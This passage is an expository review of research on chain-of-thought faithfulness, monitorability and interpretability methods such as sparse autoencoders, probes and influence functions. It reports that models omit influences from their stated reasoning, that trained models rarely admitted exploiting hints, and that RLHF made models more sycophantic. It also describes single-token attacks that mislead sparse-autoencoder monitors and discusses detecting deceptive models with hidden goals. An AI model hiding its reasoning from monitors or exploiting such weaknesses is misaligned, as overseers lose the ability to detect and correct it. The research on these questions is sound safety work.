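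*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, contrary to what researchers usually conclude from hint tests. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to check one option more closely and find a convincing argument for it. That argument would then have contributed to the answer, even if the written reasoning left out the professor's opinion. But an incomplete account can be as bad as a false one for an auditor who wants to know whether race influenced a decision, because she needs to know about every influence.

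Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that picked *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of television shows and wrote that the show had been a big hit. The model picked it in all 30 attempts when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last. The show was equally famous in both cases, so its position had much more influence than the stated reason.

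### Faithfulness and monitorability

AI developers hope to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, or by having another model read it. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if such a reader can detect the behaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because an unfaithful chain of thought may still contain enough clues to reveal that a model is cheating, and a faithful one may be too difficult to judge.

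*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two experiments. In one, a reasoning model analysed computer code for security flaws, and three OpenAI models judged its analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They still gave the right label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across three reasoning models, they recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two people with the same information agreed with each other much more than the judges agreed with either.

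The judges failed because they could not evaluate the reasoning, so their failure is no evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful, though the experiment doesn't show that it was faithful either. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random patterns were removed, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

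In the other experiment, the questions contained a false claim that an expert supported a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified all 11 cases in which the claim had changed the answer and all 11 in which it had not. But the monitor also had the correct answer, and a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence about the reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of cases, but the researchers could not establish whether those mentions matched how the claim had affected the answer.

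Both experiments are small, and better monitors might do well on the security task. Li, Ma and colleagues accept this, but point out that a better monitor would not make the reasoning faithful. They want researchers to report separately whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation, whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether a particular monitor can use the reasoning. The group's two papers from 2024 and its paper on drafts mostly provide evidence on the second question.

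Other researchers consider monitorability more important for safety than faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it, and argue that a monitor needs reasoning it can use, whether or not it is faithful. If a model can't carry out a harmful task without writing out the steps, a monitor has a chance to see them. The cutting test is useful here because it shows whether the model needs the steps.

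This chance may be limited. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Researchers don't know how a model reasoned, so *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats the existing measures of faithfulness as proxies and examines whether training a model to do better on one also improves its scores on the others. Even if several measures agreed, they could share a flaw. For instance, the cutting test and the dots test both give low scores to a model that can answer without written steps.

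A newer kind of test measures whether a model's written reasoning helps predict its answers to similar questions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a version developed by Mayne and colleagues. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has diabetes. Other models then try to predict that model's answer for a second patient, who is identical except for a higher genetic risk. If their predictions are more accurate after they read the model's reasoning about the first patient, the reasoning contained information about how the model decides.

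Both patients come from real data, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that weaken many tests of feature attributions. However, the result depends on which models make the predictions. Strong models can often predict the answer without the reasoning, so seeing it can't improve their predictions as much.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes also using tests like these as training targets. Hase and Potts (2026) present a training method with the same aim in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Such training goes further than the fine-tuning that Ley and colleagues tried, because it can reward a model for behaving as its reasoning implies instead of showing it examples to imitate. But researchers would still have to check the model with tests not used in training.

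Developers don't yet publish enough results for outsiders to make such checks. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. The paper recommends comparing a model's scores before and after the later stages of training to show whether that training made its reasoning less faithful. Outsiders can do this only if the developer releases the earlier version or publishes its scores.

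## Explanations from inside the model, and interpretability for alignment

A chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer, so researchers also look for explanations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Much of this work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers hope to detect whether a model is deceiving people or pursuing a hidden goal, and to steer its behaviour by changing its activations.

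A rejected loan applicant wants the reason for one decision and a way to reverse it. An auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses race, and must allow for the possibility that the lender is hiding it. An alignment researcher often has full access to the model, but wants to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested, and the model itself might be deceiving them. *ObserverBench* (2026), a test of whether measurements of a model's internals help people choose interventions, describes related work on AI control, in which researchers test safety measures against the strategies of a deliberately subversive model.

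### SpLiCE: pictures as sums of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) explains the activations of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives a picture and a suitable caption similar embeddings, so people can use it to search and classify pictures, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. SpLiCE rewrites a picture's embedding as a short weighted sum of the embeddings of words.

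The researchers built a vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of pictures that developers have used to train most versions of CLIP. It contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, without near-duplicates. CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average picture from each picture and the average concept from each concept. It then looks for the weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

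‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ · Σ wᵢ

Here z is the picture's embedding and each column of C is one concept's embedding. The first term measures how far the weighted sum of concepts is from the picture, and the second penalises the total weight. If the concepts had zero similarity to each other, a concept with a similarity of 0.7 to the picture would get a weight of 0.7 − λ, and any concept with a similarity below λ would get zero. The researchers ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" doesn't describe anything.

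With about 5 to 20 concepts per picture, SpLiCE classified pictures nearly as well as the full embeddings did. But its sums of concepts were often no closer to the original embeddings than sums of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is meaningless "noise", such as lighting or camera position. That is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which SpLiCE described pictures as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". Some of the missing part may have no short name. Many ImageNet classes are animals like the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved the results considerably. A vocabulary of common caption words is good enough for describing photographs but would be poor for finding a concept that nobody expected.

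SpLiCE revealed a bias in CIFAR100, a widely used dataset of small images. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked at the 600 images in the "woman" class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

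They also edited the explanations of celebrity pictures by setting the weights for glasses and eyewear to zero. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%, so the weights for glasses carried information that the classifier used. However, this classifier worked from SpLiCE's version of the embeddings, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier using CLIP's own embeddings would lose.

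### Testing explanations by editing them

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, turned this kind of edit into a general test for language models. If a feature inside the model stands for references to Paris, increasing it should make the model write about Paris. They compared four ways of reading activations:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many thousands. People or another language model then label each feature, usually by looking at texts that activate it.
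- The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts activations into a score for every possible next word, and applies it to an earlier layer. Each feature is therefore a word or part of a word.
- The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise one concept in the activations.

A sparse autoencoder calculates

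z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where h is the model's activations, z the features, φ a function that sets most of them to zero, and ĥ the reconstruction. To edit a feature, the researchers set it to a multiple of the largest value in z, converted the result back into activations, and let the model continue from there. The two lenses had no such conversion, so the researchers added an approximate one. For probes, they added a multiple of the probe's weights directly to h. They measured the strength of every edit by how far it moved the activations in proportion to their original size.

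The tests used ten simple topics, such as yoga, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke. An edit succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model also rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94).

The lenses generally did best on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They made the model mention the topic about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. Sparse autoencoders and probes needed much larger edits. Strong edits of any kind led to endless repetition. Telling the model to talk about the topic, which the researchers could try on every model except GPT-2, worked better than all the methods. Prompting was also generally better for three harder concepts: religious references, gendered language and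 writing in French.

The probes had recognised the topics with 100% accuracy in training and testing. A probe can therefore identify a concept perfectly without finding the direction in the activations that makes the model talk about it. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes learned coincidental patterns in the training sentences. They attribute the poor results of sparse autoencoders to bad labels. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for beans.

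Edits from the lenses were also almost at right angles to those from sparse autoencoders, even when both made the model mention the topic. The researchers suggest that lenses pick up the word the model is about to write, while sparse autoencoders and probes pick up what it has already read. If so, a test that counts words in the output favours the lenses, much as some tests of feature attributions favour methods that alter the input the same way the tests do.

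The success of prompting matters more for steering than for detecting deception. A developer who only wants a model to write about yoga can use a prompt and doesn't need to edit the model's activations. But a prompt can't show whether a model has a hidden goal, and a deceptive model might still follow the prompt.

Later proposals make such tests more demanding. *ObserverBench* checks whether a more accurate picture of the model's internals leads to a better choice of action. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six measures, including whether an edit can also reverse the behaviour, whether it works on new inputs, and how much it disturbs behaviour it was not meant to change.

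### Sparse autoencoders and one-word changes

A monitor that relies on sparse autoencoder features has to give similar readings for similar texts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), first titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues measured how much the features change when a single token changes. They compared the most active features before and after the change. If a sentence has 50 active features and 35 of them are still among the top 50 afterwards, the overlap is 70%.

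The researchers searched for the most damaging single token. With a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, the overlap on a set of harmful requests fell to between 20% and 30%. When they instead tried to imitate an unrelated harmless text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with it. They could also turn most of the individual features they selected on or off, including about 90% of those they tried to turn off. They could not turn on the features that were least active for a text, probably because many of these never respond to any input.

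The features can change even without an attack. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. But synonyms did not switch any of the selected individual features on or off. The texts were also short, usually 5 to 30 tokens, so a single word was a substantial part of each.

Li and colleagues tested whether the language model's own activations had changed as much by training probes on them to recognise a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. After the adversarial changes, the probes missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the sparse autoencoder. Their evidence is good for these broad properties, but a probe for harmfulness doesn't measure whether the rest of the activations stayed the same. The changes were also designed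 to mislead the autoencoder, and a probe might do much worse against changes designed to mislead it.

The researchers conclude that these features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. They don't reject sparse autoencoders altogether, and suggest using such attacks to find and filter out the unreliable features.

### Features that last longer than a word

Another complaint about sparse autoencoders is that many of their features are trivial. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) cite a Gemma 2 2B feature that responds to the word "The" at the start of a sentence. They blame the usual training, which treats each token independently. That training makes no use of the fact that a passage about photosynthesis, for example, keeps the same subject while its grammar changes from word to word.

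Their version reserves 20% of the features for high-level content. These have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% fill in what is missing. An existing type, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, already divides features in a similar way. The new part is a penalty that encourages the high-level features to stay similar from one token to the next:

−log [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σ exp(s(zₜ, z′ₜ₋₁)) ]

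Here zₜ is the set of high-level features for a token, zₜ₋₁ is the set for the token before it, and s measures their similarity. The sum runs over the preceding tokens from all the texts in the training batch, including the token's own. Suppose there are two texts in the batch. If a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the one from the other text, the penalty is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, it is 0.69. The autoencoder therefore can't reduce the penalty by giving every text the same features. (The full version also adds the same penalty with the roles of the two tokens reversed.)

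On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal version compared with two existing types as follows:

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Share of features that ever become active | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Change between neighbouring tokens, high-level features | 0.10 | 0.15 | not applicable |
| Accuracy of the labels, as scored by a language model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

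The penalty rewards smoothness directly, so the smoother features are not independent evidence of success. The labels were no more accurate than before. The researchers got better evidence by using the features to predict the subject of an exam question, the question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal features were considerably better at predicting the subject and the question, and hardly worse at predicting the part of speech. For a smaller model, replacing the comparison between texts with a simple reward for smoothness reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on the subject and 10 on the question.

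Bhalla and colleagues then used the features to study data that developers use for alignment training. In Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless responses, people chose the better of two responses to each prompt. As expected, features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected responses, but so were features for formal language and quotations. The researchers read the responses and found that this was because people often had to choose between a long, harmful answer and a short, irrelevant one, and chose the short one. A model trained on these choices might learn to prefer short or unhelpful answers. The features that a Matryoshka autoencoder highlighted, such as bicycle parts, did not help explain the choices.

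The temporal features also steered the model better than those of other sparse autoencoders in a test that used 30 features and followed the group's earlier method. They changed the subject of the text without making the model repeat itself, and they worked over a wider range of steering strengths.

### Tracing alignment training back to its data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used the same Anthropic data to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of alignment training. They fine-tuned four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the responses people had chosen. They then used each of two common algorithms, PPO and DPO, to train the models further to favour chosen responses over rejected ones.

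| What they tested | Average change after RLHF |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more often |
| Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 25% worse |
| Revealing private details | 12% more often |
| Writing toxic text | No clear change |

Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from the first stage, when the models learned to imitate chosen responses. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. This could also explain part of the improvement in ethics. In that test, the researchers described 983 actions, all wrong, and asked whether each was against human morality. A model that had merely learned to say yes more often would do better on this test and worse on the one about stereotypes. Including harmless actions would have shown whether the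 models had become better at telling right from wrong.

To find the training examples responsible, the researchers used influence functions, a form of data attribution. These estimate how giving more weight to a training example z would change the model's loss L, a measure of its error, on a test example z′:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇ terms are the slopes of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the loss on the training data curves. Roughly, if the two slopes point in the same direction, training on z also reduces the loss on z′. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of parameters. Li and colleagues adapted an existing approximation to each stage of training. For PPO, they applied it to the reward model, which scores responses during training, rather than to the language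 model.

The researchers checked the results using examples they had picked out by hand as probably harmful, and the scores mostly matched their expectations. This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. A stronger test would be to remove the examples with the worst scores, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour improved. The researchers suggest removing such examples, but their main experiments don't test this. They also describe the loss functions as convex, which the method assumes but which generally isn't true for the parameters of a neural network. The models are small by current standards, and the researchers expect larger ones to behave similarly but haven't tested this.

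### The same techniques under different names

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attributing a model's output to its input, its training data or its internal components is largely the same task. The paper, which Lakkaraju co-wrote, first appeared as *Building Bridges, Not Walls*. It sorts the methods of all three fields by technique, with examples such as these:

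| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use slopes | Plain gradient | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Activation patching compares three runs of a model. Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of France and gives Paris a probability of 0.9. After researchers add noise to the question, the probability falls to 0.1. They then repeat the noisy run but restore one component's activations to their original values. If the probability rises to 0.7, restoring that component recovers 0.6 of the 0.8 lost.

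Repeating this for every component takes a long time, so attribution patching estimates the effect instead. It multiplies the difference between the original and noisy activations by the slope of the output in the noisy run. This has the same form as Gradient × Input, with the noisy activation as the baseline, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose a component raises the output only when its activation is above zero, just as the lender gives points only for income above a threshold. If the noisy value is −0.1 and the original is 1, restoring the original raises the output by 1. But the slope at −0.1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

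Zhang and colleagues list three problems that the fields share. The methods need too much computation for large models, give different results when rerun with different random choices, and lack reliable tests of quality. They also hypothesize that the group's account of feature attributions as local approximations might extend to training data and model components. They acknowledge that some methods don't fit their scheme, including sparse autoencoders, which are central to the group's recent work on model internals.

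### How far the comparison holds

Sparse autoencoders resemble feature attributions in that both replace something complicated with a simpler approximation. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee treated any explanation of a model's prediction as a simpler model of the original. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations with a sum of a few features. As with the postcode rule, a close match doesn't prove that these features are the right ones.

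Explanations from inside the model have the same problems. Replacing a word with a synonym changes which features are active, much as LIME can give one applicant different reasons on different days. Methods that identify the same concept can recommend almost unrelated edits. The label "references to coffee" is plausible but sometimes false. Bhalla and colleagues also note that an edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, just as LIME and SHAP can rely on unrealistic applicants. *ObserverBench* cites evidence that interactions between components can hide or exaggerate the effect of patching, just as interactions between features cause SHAP and permutation importance to disagree.

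The strongest reason to treat the fields separately is that researchers with access to the inside of a model can change its mechanism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference data, and support claims about cause and effect only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Patching a component leaves everything before it unchanged, so the researcher sees what the change does to the model. An auditor who could open the classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME would find the detector and both decision rules. A neural network is much harder to read, but its owner can't hide a component from someone who has all the weights.

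This difference is real but easy to overstate. LIME also intervenes, by changing inputs and observing the output. Access to the mechanism helps only if the researcher knows which part to change and what it represents, and in the group's tests, the probes and sparse autoencoders often failed to provide that information.

The fields also differ in how they use explanations. A loan applicant receives a single explanation and has to act on it, whereas a researcher looking for unknown problems can treat an explanation as a suggestion and check it. SpLiCE's explanations pointed to a problem with women's clothing in CIFAR100, and researchers confirmed it by looking at the pictures. The temporal features led to the discovery about short answers in the same way. A method that is often wrong can still be useful for this if its suggestions are easy to check. It is much less suitable as the only way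 to detect a deceptive model, because when it misses the deception, researchers have no suggestion to check.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the fields can share techniques even if they have different aims and have benefited from developing separately. This is convincing for methods like activation patching and Occlusion, but it doesn't show that an explanation good enough for one purpose will be good enough for the other.

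### Probes and sparse autoencoders in safety tasks

Simple probes have done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting things that researchers can already define and label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes that use sparse autoencoder features against ordinary methods such as logistic regression on 113 datasets. The sparse autoencoder probes did worse on average, including in the difficult conditions where the researchers had expected them to help. Ordinary methods could also provide many of the same insights. Bhalla and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may have no advantage over probes for well-known harms, and recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for discovering unexpected features and for steering.

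*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful before the model starts to answer. The probes scored above 0.9 on a standard measure, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. This is a good result, but harmful requests may be rare in practice, and then most of the requests a probe flags could be harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a probe catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would find eight harmful requests and raise 999 false alarms.

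These probes also detect what a user wants, which is easier than detecting that a model is hiding something. Researchers can collect and label thousands of harmful requests. They have no comparable collection of models with known hidden goals, so they may have to train probes on staged deception, which might look different inside the model from real deception. A successful probe also doesn't show what causes the behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this distinction in its title, and the group's own probes illustrate it, because they recognised every topic but were poor at steering.

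Larger sparse autoencoders are not necessarily better either. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the features of autoencoders for two image models with concepts that people had labelled. They then changed specific attributes of the images and checked whether the matching features responded. Autoencoders with more features sometimes responded less accurately.

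### Influence and resemblance

The clearest link between the two fields is the researchers who have worked in both, such as Bhalla and Srinivas, who moved from feature attributions to activations. Li and colleagues also took a central idea of their robustness paper from research on post-hoc explanations. This was Sebastian Bordt and colleagues' distinction between cooperative settings and adversarial ones, in which the provider and recipient of an explanation have conflicting goals. Neuron Shapley also links the fields by extending earlier work with Shapley values to the parts of a network.

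There is less evidence that the group has influenced alignment research in return. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for images, cites the group's robustness paper and a survey on the robustness of explanations, but the citations alone don't show that either work influenced the study.

Many of the other similarities could have arisen independently. Zhang and colleagues' table shows only that activation patching and Occlusion use a similar technique, and they describe the fields as having developed largely apart. AxBench, a test of steering methods that appeared a few months after the group's paper on intervention, also found that sparse autoencoders were of little use for steering, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the two projects as independent.
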